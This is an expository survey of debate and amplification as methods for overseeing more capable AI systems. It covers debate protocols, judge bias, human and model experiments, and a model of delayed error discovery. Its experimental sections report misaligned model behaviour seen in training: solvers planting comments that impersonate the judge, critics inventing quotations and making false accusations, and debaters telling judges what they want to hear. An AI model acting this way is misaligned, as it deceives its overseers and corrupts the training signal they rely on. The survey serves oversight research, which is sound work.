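Alice can hide the extra prime anywhere, but her figures have to add up, so at least one is false at every stage. Counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 splits instead of five, and the judge would still test only one number.

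A tree of humans could do the same count by having each person split a range in two and add the replies. PSPACE can be defined by adversarial games of polynomial length or, equivalently, by recursion of polynomial depth. Debate matches the first definition and amplification the second, so the two are equally powerful by this measure.

Debate has a practical advantage, though. A tree of pairwise comparisons needs about ten levels to find the best of a thousand holiday destinations, while a debate needs two moves, in which Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if he can. Debate also doesn't need people to come up with the sub-questions, whereas HCH does. Amplification could gain this advantage if developers trained its question-asking model to expose mistakes, but that would make it more like debate.

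Debate may also need very little of the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose a circuit of a million simple logical operations could answer the question. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes about 20 bits, and then three bits of Alice's record to check that operation. More generally, for every question that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

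These results assume that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge gets the final step right, and that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false claim. In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know the correct count for every range. Irving and colleagues presented the complexity results as analogies and did not expect real machine learning systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### Flaws that nobody can find

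In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how debate can fail when an honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot say where. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes.

Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows this is false, because a quick test shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors. But he has no feasible way to find the factors, so he has to guess which range to dispute. Alice then divides that range into ten more, and Bob has to guess again. If the smaller prime factor of x has 300 digits, Bob has to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

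The judge in this example could run the quick test, but most questions have no equivalent. The judge also can't reject every argument of this form, because if x were prime, an honest Alice could make the same argument and Bob would again fail to find a flaw.

Obfuscated arguments had come up naturally in earlier experiments with debate. Amplification has the same problem. A model asked whether one of the ranges contains a factor would do well to answer no, since that is nearly always right. The human combining the answers would then conclude that x is prime. HCH itself could avoid the mistake by giving every possible factor to a different person, but it would need more people than there are atoms in the universe.

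### Writing the argument out in full

One solution is to require Alice to write down every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol that works as follows:

1. Alice carries out the task and records each step in enough detail for a person to check it.
2. Bob reads the record and names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

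They proved that an honest debater can win this game with little more work than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the task. Obfuscation fails because Bob can go through the record and find the false step. But to argue that x is prime in this way, Alice would have to write out about 10³⁰⁰ divisions.

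Human judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also gave a probabilistic version of the protocol. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must decide whether one has a clear methodological flaw. She says a human rater would find one with probability 3/4. The protocol then answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and the review continues from that answer. Alice and Bob each supply part of the random number, so neither can steer the review through a series of individually plausible judgments to an unlikely conclusion. If Bob disputes the 3/4, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find a flaw.

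The honest side wins this version at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgments needed depends on K, which measures how much small errors in the probabilities can change the final answer. Even with K = 1, the published constants require about 20 million judgments, because the judge has to detect errors as small as one part in 600. A practical protocol would have to offer a weaker guarantee.

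The larger limitation is that the argument must be short enough for someone to write down. The protocol could match a tree of people whose combined work would fit in a very long document, but not the exponentially large trees that give HCH its full theoretical power. The debaters must also predict human judgments accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the judgments themselves are wrong.

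### Letting the honest side be unsure

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, branching arguments of the original proposal, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives a probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits the claim into subclaims.
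3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. Alice gains, at Bob's expense, if it differs from his first one in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks the subclaim where she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat the process for it, with larger rewards each time.
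6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

In the example of the large number x, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each of Alice's subclaims is then 90% likely to be true, although her overall claim is certainly false. If she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. The tenth time she will lose 0.9, so on average she gains nothing unless she knows which range contains the factor.

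But Bob can also defeat some true arguments by casting a little doubt on every step, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if disturbing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies supported the drug, one error among those 50 would overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 50.

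Their main theorem has two parts. If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its subclaims, honesty earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, where d is the number of times she splits a claim. And for any strategy she uses, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. Lying therefore costs her reward. An unstable argument may cost an honest Alice the debate, but it does not help a dishonest one to win. (The version of July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability differently.)

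The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet in practice. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, it can ensure that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly. But she must have stable arguments that she fully understands for all but about 4 in 100,000 questions, and training must bring both debaters equally close to their best possible rewards. The bound on Bob's computing grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that a good strategy exists for Bob. It builds that strategy using the right answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find it.

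*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these weaknesses. In its protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that small errors would overturn her conclusion. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true exactly when most of 99 papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support her conclusion, even if he knows nothing about the papers.

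With three levels of such claims, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose the lie. Checking every statement would mean reading 99³, or nearly a million. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument without assumptions about how human judgments relate to each other.

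A similar condition appears in work on systems with no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols for a single AI to prove that it has correctly carried out a task involving human judgments. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) notes that this can't be done efficiently for arbitrary tasks of this kind, so it considers only robust ones. Three different approaches therefore have trouble unless an argument can survive some errors.

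This seems to favour HCH, which could in principle check every step of a delicate argument. But a tree of real people would also do badly on such arguments. If a conclusion depends on 100 judgments and people get each one right 99% of the time, all 100 will be right only 37% of the time. Debate's restriction to stable arguments is therefore less of a disadvantage than it first appears, at least on questions that depend on human judgment. Mathematical proofs are delicate too, but a computer can check them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

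### Would training find the honest strategy?

Even if honesty wins under perfect play, a model still has to learn to play that way. Hubinger objects that nobody can describe what optimal play looks like when the judge is human. The theorems treat the judge as a program or as a source of answers that are correct by definition, and neither describes a person reading a clever argument. HCH also depends on how people behave, but those people can follow instructions about how to work, while debaters will do whatever wins.

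*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know in advance which arguments the judge accepts, and who learn from one verdict at a time without ever seeing the right answer. There are problems that opposing debaters can never learn in this setting, even though a winning honest strategy exists. Debaters who cooperate to find the truth can learn the same problems after a fixed number of mistakes. However, models trained to win approval might cooperate to fool the judge instead, so cooperation is not necessarily a safe substitute.

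Lechner and colleagues also found that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many extra mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause little more than k extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, for any number d, there are problems that a learner can master after d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts on these problems cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real questions resemble them.

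### A biased judge

*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, which summarises a conversation with John Wentworth, compares debate to an efficient market. Suppose people always expect a lollipop to give them three times as much pleasure as it does. Competition will still drive the price down to the cost of production, but producers will make far too many lollipops. Similarly, competition makes debaters efficient at persuading the judge, but that leads to the truth only if the truth is what persuades the judge.

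Debate training can amplify a small bias in the judge. Suppose that after hearing the best arguments on both sides of a question, a judge chooses the false answer 60% of the time. A debater who gives the true answer then wins only 40% of debates, so training pushes both debaters towards the false answer, and the finished system may give it almost every time. A model that imitated the judge would be wrong only 60% of the time. By the same process, a judge who is right 60% of the time could train a system that is nearly always right.

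The outcome therefore depends on whether the judge's bias survives the best rebuttal. The post argues that it often will, because a false idea can be short and attractive but take a textbook to rebut. The longer explanation also gives a dishonest opponent more steps to attack. One commenter replied that long arguments are in fact less likely to be sound, so judges are right to trust them less. That is reasonable if the judge knows nothing else about an argument, but it does not help with true conclusions that need a long explanation.

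Irving and colleagues had already raised the worry that people might believe whatever they want to hear. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, choosing judges who are less prone to bias, or identifying the kinds of question that people cannot judge. Voting would make the problem worse if most judges share the bias. Identifying the questions that people cannot judge is more promising because developers could leave them out of training, but developers would need some other way to find out where judges go wrong.

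### What a fallible person can verify

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a judge who is unbiased but may still make mistakes, such as misreading a table, can safely accept a claim from a single AI with no opponent. In its example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule has any clashes by repeatedly picking one requirement at random, such as that Lee's two sessions do not overlap, and comparing it with the records. The organiser rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

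Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most:

1 − c × (1 − q)

To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below δ, the person keeps checking until the product of these probabilities falls to δ. But the person may also reject a true claim by mistake at each check. If the AI always answers adequately, the chance of accepting a true claim after n checks is at least cⁿ.

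Suppose the organiser performs 95% of checks correctly and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule. If the schedule has 20 requirements and might break only one, a random check catches the problem at most one time in 20. The organiser then needs 62 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule falls to 4%. If each check instead caught a false claim half the time, the organiser would need only five passes, and the guaranteed chance would be 77%.

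This shows how much an opponent could help. If Bob can find the clash and point to it, the organiser has to compare only two entries. If he can't, the organiser must go back to checking at random, and each check must be quite likely to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues leave those checks to be defined for each application. They exist for a schedule or a matrix calculation, but it is hard to see what they would be for a philosophical argument.

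### Debate as a defence against bad arguments

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives a reason to use debate that does not depend on splitting questions into parts or on matching HCH. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that there are no "indescribable hellworlds", meaning that if a proposal would be terrible by a person's own values, some explanation would make the person see this. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater.

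An AI trained only to produce defeaters would learn to produce convincing false ones. Demski therefore also assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, including every bad objection. A debate can then continue until someone exposes the dishonest move. In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that the person's friend Sally would take the kitten, and the second concedes.

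To encourage such concessions, Demski changes the scoring. A debater gets 1 point for an apparently decisive reply, the opponent loses 2, and conceding costs nothing. Suppose a debater makes a false reply that the opponent will certainly defeat unless the debate ends first, which happens with probability p. The expected score is:

1 − 2 × (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below one half, so conceding is better. If the penalty for defeat were only 1 point, the expected score would be p, and trying to get the last word would always be worthwhile.

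Demski claims less for debate than Irving and colleagues do. For debate to reach PSPACE, the judge has to accept any claim about a huge calculation that the opponent doesn't dispute. In Demski's version, the judge considers each claim on its merits, so debate reaches only NP, and the later exchanges protect the judge from being fooled. Debate would then fall well short of an unlimited HCH, though letting the judge start further debates on sub-questions might recover some of the difference. One commenter argued that the scheme still relies on a weak form of factored cognition, because a claim, its best objection and the best reply to that objection already form a tree.

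Under Demski's scoring, a debater who expects unfair but convincing objections also does best to concede early, even when the opponent is wrong. Vojtech Kovarik had argued that debaters should always have exactly opposed interests, since otherwise they may gain by not pointing out each other's flaws. After a discussion with Rohin Shah, Demski acknowledged that he had given little argument for the new scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, no scoring rule will let the judge tell an honest debate from a dishonest one.

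## What have experiments with debate found?

Researchers have to test by experiment whether a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, because the answer depends on the judge, the debaters and the subject. They usually take questions with known answers and compare a judge's verdicts with and without an opponent's objections. A useful opponent makes the judge reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. A judge who believed every objection would reject every answer, including the right ones.

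No experiment has compared debate with HCH. Researchers have instead compared it with consultancy or with the same judge working alone. Their results are therefore evidence about how much debate improves on ordinary approval, but only indirect evidence about how it would compare with HCH.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first experiments used short stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a setup in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not, but the debaters can show the judge certified quotations. In consultancy, the single adviser has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

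Results depended on whether the judge could read the story being debated. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of debate did not help people who could consult the text. Debate beat consultancy when the text was hidden from judges, both in Michael and colleagues' 2023 study with human debaters and in Khan and colleagues' 2024 study with language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes some of this gain to debaters fetching evidence, rather than to judges getting better at checking arguments. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, weak models judged stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic with nothing hidden. Debate did only slightly better than consultancy there, and often no better than letting the judge answer alone.

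Hiding the text from the judge makes an experiment easier to run, but it doesn't closely resemble overseeing a more capable system. A judge overseeing such a system can often see everything relevant and still not know whether the answer is right. Recent experiments have mostly studied this harder case.

### One critique does most of the work

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles. The same model, given different instructions, acted as a critic and said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The solver and critic then argued further, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the solver defended its solution without a critic replying. It had chosen the solution itself, so it never had to argue for something it thought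 was wrong.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything scores badly, even if most of the answers are right. On this measure, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no difference for the other two. For one of those three pairs, the gain fell to 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

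In a later update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | Answer and defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
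| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

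The scores for the answer alone are probably the most relevant baseline, because a judge in ordinary approval training often sees nothing else. Full debate raised scores above this baseline by 15 to 19 points in three rows and by 5 points in one. In the other four rows, it made little difference or lowered them. On mathematics, consultancy, where the judge hears a one-sided defence, lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points, so much of debate's advantage over consultancy there came from consultancy misleading the judge.

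Where debate helped in the original five pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right solutions about equally often under both. For training, this is more valuable than a drop in rejected right solutions, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to give more like it, while failing to reward a right one only wastes an example.

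Checking was easier than solving in all five pairs. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and, as critics, judged 76% to 91% of the solutions correctly. But debate helped only where the critic was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. In a sample of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic but only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Since both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't separate their effects.

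Argument after the first critique made very little difference to the verdict. In the pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the first critique agreed with judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

Even the successful judges may have been deferring to the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of this drop. But if judges benefit mostly from believing a critic that is usually right, the benefit could disappear once training rewards the critic for winning. For this reason, one commenter objected that the set-up was closer to a grader with extra help than to adversarial debate.

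The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because consultancy encourages a habit of agreeing, which macro-F1 penalises. Elasky and colleagues then calculated ordinary accuracy. The three pairs that had benefited on puzzles and programming still gained 8 to 11 points over consultancy, but no pair gained more than 5 points on mathematics.

### People and models as judges

People might make better use of a debate than weak models do. In a 2026 study with 507 participants, Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, one copy might argue that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and the other that it only supported exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

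Accuracy among people who read a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they started below chance, so a debate that only made them doubt their false beliefs and guess would have raised it to 50%. A second group, who read a debate before discussing it with each other, provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading, which guessing would not explain, although this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

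Combining people's verdicts also seemed to help. Carro and colleagues calculated how small groups would have voted, giving more weight to more confident members, and found that accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not raise accuracy further.

More confident people were also more likely to be right. After reading a debate, 61% of participants were right overall, compared with 75% of those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could reward answers only when judges are that confident, but this would mean discarding nearly three quarters of the verdicts. Training would also then favour arguments that make people confident, and Wen and colleagues' reading experiment showed that models can learn to make people confident in wrong answers.

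Models judging the same debates had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to start with a true or false belief about the topic, to imitate people with prior opinions. Debate corrected some of the false beliefs in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. But the accuracy of Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it.

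Without instructions to hold a belief, the larger models finished with much higher accuracy than the human participants, because they could already answer many of the questions. Models instructed to hold false beliefs may have been role-playing, so the results don't show that people are simply better judges. They do suggest that a developer can't assume a debate that helps people will also help a model used in their place, or that a debate that helps one model will help another.

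Adding more model judges did not fix this, as panels of seven were about as accurate as panels of three. In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, judges who held a correct minority view abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while those who held a wrong one corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panel used different models, with judges abandoning correct minority views 18.7% of the time and correcting wrong ones 25.8% of the time. This fits the worry that copies of one judge make the same errors, though the mixed panels also gave each judge a different persona, which may have contributed.

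### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Debate depends on honest arguments having some advantage, and the evidence for that is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment on subjective questions, all four debaters had an advantage when arguing for views they already held, including OpenAI's o3, which won over 70% of its debates. This is mildly encouraging, since a model that lies has to argue against what it believes.

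However, the models often chose to argue against those views when they learned that the judge's character would incline it towards the other side. They rarely did so without that information. If training rewards winning, a model may therefore learn to tell judges what they already think, even when it would have argued better for its own view.

When debaters took turns, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, strongly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. In a simultaneous debate, neither side sees the other's new argument before writing its own, and researchers can swap the order in which the judge reads the two arguments. This format is harder to use when a critic's job is to respond to a solution, because the critic has to see the solution first.

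### Letting the experts agree

A judge might do better if the debaters could concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models gave different answers, one of them correct. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer.

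Weak models, which were right only 19.6% of the time on their own, judged the results. Averaged across the experiment's conditions, their accuracy was:

- 49.2% after a debate
- 57.0% after reading a separate defence of each answer
- 62.1% after the models had tried to resolve their disagreement

Random guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%, so debate didn't help these judges choose. On the hardest questions, from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, judges averaged 38% after debates and 55% after reading separate defences. The models' replies to each other seem to have made the right answer harder to identify. With a stronger judge, GPT-4, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

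The judge contributed almost nothing to the apparent improvement from collaboration. The models came to agree in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then nearly always accepted their answer. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than collaboration.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and competent, in which case a developer may not need much oversight. If training has taught both models to please the judge, they could agree on a convincing wrong answer, and neither would object. Debate is meant for that situation, so a fairer comparison would include models with a reason to mislead.

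### When the overseen model is much stronger

In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they compared four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. They rated players using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. For a given gap, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

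Researchers have also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Making the gap between models smaller makes each step more likely to succeed, but it also means that more steps are needed. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten steps in a chain succeed about 60% of the time. Approval-based amplification has a similar structure, because each new model learns from a judge who relies on the previous one.

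Debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge. Carro and colleagues note that in the 2024 DeepMind study, debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model. A judge has little to learn from debaters who know no more than it does, and can't follow the argument if it knows far less than they do. Carro and colleagues' human participants don't fit this pattern neatly, since they probably knew far less about the topics than Claude Opus 4.5 and still seemed to benefit. But the statements were short and needed no long reasoning, so a lack of knowledge may have been less of a handicap.

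### Training models by debate

None of the debaters in the experiments described so far were specially trained to win. Training is a much harder test, because it gives a model many chances to learn what fools the judge. A 2023 attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, reported a gain of about four percentage points.

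Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment is the most informative so far. The critic raised peak accuracy on new mathematics problems by only about two points, but it made a much larger difference later in training. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

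With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters on tasks with no answer key, where developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers, which reached 77.3% accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few questions on which a judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

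The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limiting its objections to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, though some subtle errors may take more than 150 words to explain. Even with the limit, the critic stopped conceding when solutions were correct, despite instructions to do so, and quibbled about the wording of problems.

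The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique. Rebuttals may therefore help when a trained critic is dishonest and the judge can't check much alone, even though they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

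Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Users see only the solver's first answer, so a lying critic does no harm if the solver still learns to be right. This argument is reasonable as long as a correct solution remains the easiest way to survive the critic's attacks. But in a separate test, when they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it learned very slowly. Another critic, which only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, learned to do so well, so knowing the truth was evidently not enough to persuade this judge of it.

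Another team got less reassuring results when it trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. With a weak judge, debate raised the solver's accuracy more than consultancy did, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver's accuracy kept rising anyway, apparently because a correct solution still had the best chance of acceptance. The experiment used only one random seed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which left less to learn than in their own experiment.

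It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and picking those the judge rated highest. On programming problems and formal proofs, this lowered accuracy. Adding an untrained critic largely fixed the problem, and selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further benefit. The group's main experiment tested 28 questions. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment chose from at most 20 solutions per question, whereas a long training run gives a solver time to learn how to get past a critic that never changes.

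In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran a first test of prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to cope with obfuscated arguments. They trained language models to play it on reasoning tasks with long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still found that the incentives were misaligned.

### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers could not otherwise tell whether the judge was right. Carro and colleagues instead used subjective questions, so their experiment could measure only persuasion. Experiments in mathematics and programming may also overstate how well debate would work in other fields, because a critic can point to a wrong step or supply an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can check it. An objection to a research plan or a philosophical argument may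 be just as important but much harder to check.

Kenton and colleagues suggest testing such tasks by training with a small model as judge and using a stronger model, kept out of the training, to decide which answers are really good. This would show whether debate keeps a weak judge's approval in line with a stronger judge's judgements. But if both models accepted the same bad arguments, the test would miss the problem. A comparison with HCH would also need answers to the same questions from people who divide up the work, and a way to decide which answers are better.

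## How does a delay before errors are discovered change the comparison?

Even without an answer key, people can test an answer by acting on it and seeing how it turns out, but this takes time. Until the results are known, a bad idea that judges liked makes the system that produced it look better than it is, as Hubinger warned. How long this false impression lasts depends on how many of the system's ideas are bad, how much harm they do and how quickly people find out.

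### A model of delayed discovery

A small model with invented numbers makes this concrete. People accept a batch of ideas from a system and credit each one with a value v. A share b of the ideas are bad. A bad idea keeps its credit until someone exposes it, and from then on it counts as −c, because it has wasted effort or done harm. Bad ideas come to light at a constant rate, after a time T on average, so by time t people have exposed a share 1 − exp(−t/T) of them. As far as anyone can tell, the average value per idea is then:

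apparent performance = v − b × (v + c) × (1 − exp(−t/T))

This starts at v and sinks towards v − b × (v + c), which is the true performance.

Suppose an approval-trained system's ideas seem 30% more valuable than those of a tree of humans (v = 1.3 rather than 1), but 40% of them are bad, compared with 10% of the tree's. In either case, an idea exposed as bad causes a loss of 1.

| Time since people accepted the ideas | Bad ideas exposed | Approval-trained system | Human tree |
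|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 T | 22% | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 0.54 T | 42% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| T | 63% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 3 T | 95% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Eventually | 100% | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The ranking reverses at about 0.54 T, where T is the average time errors take to surface. If T is a month, the ranking reverses at about 16 days. If T is ten years, it reverses at more than five years, and by then a developer may have trained several more systems in the same way.

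The delay affects only how long a developer might go on choosing the wrong system, not which system is better. With these numbers, the approval-trained system's lead would reflect a real advantage if fewer than about 22% of its ideas were bad.

The initial ranking misleads for longest when failures are mild. If a bad idea is merely worthless (c = 0), the ranking takes 1.25 T to flip, whereas if each bad idea causes a loss of 5 (c = 5), it flips at 0.17 T. But the loss may grow with the delay, because people build on a wrong result for as long as they believe it.

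The approval-trained system's errors may also take longer to surface, because people who look for mistakes later may miss the same ones the judges missed. If the tree's errors took two years to surface on average and the approval-trained system's took ten, the ranking would reverse after 7.7 years instead of 5.4.

So far the model has followed a single batch of ideas, but a successful system keeps producing more. Suppose output grows exponentially at a rate r. Most ideas are then recent, and few of the recent bad ones have had time to fail. Averaging over ideas of all ages, the share of bad ideas that people have exposed settles at:

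1 / (1 + r × T)

If output doubles every year, r is about 0.69. People will have exposed 95% of the bad ideas if T is a month, but only 13% if T is ten years. In the example, the approval-trained system looks better indefinitely if r × T exceeds 1.4, or T exceeds about two years with yearly doubling. Waiting does not help, because new ideas arrive faster than people find the errors in old ones. A developer could avoid this by comparing only ideas of the same age, but would still have to wait until those ideas were old enough for their errors to have been discovered.

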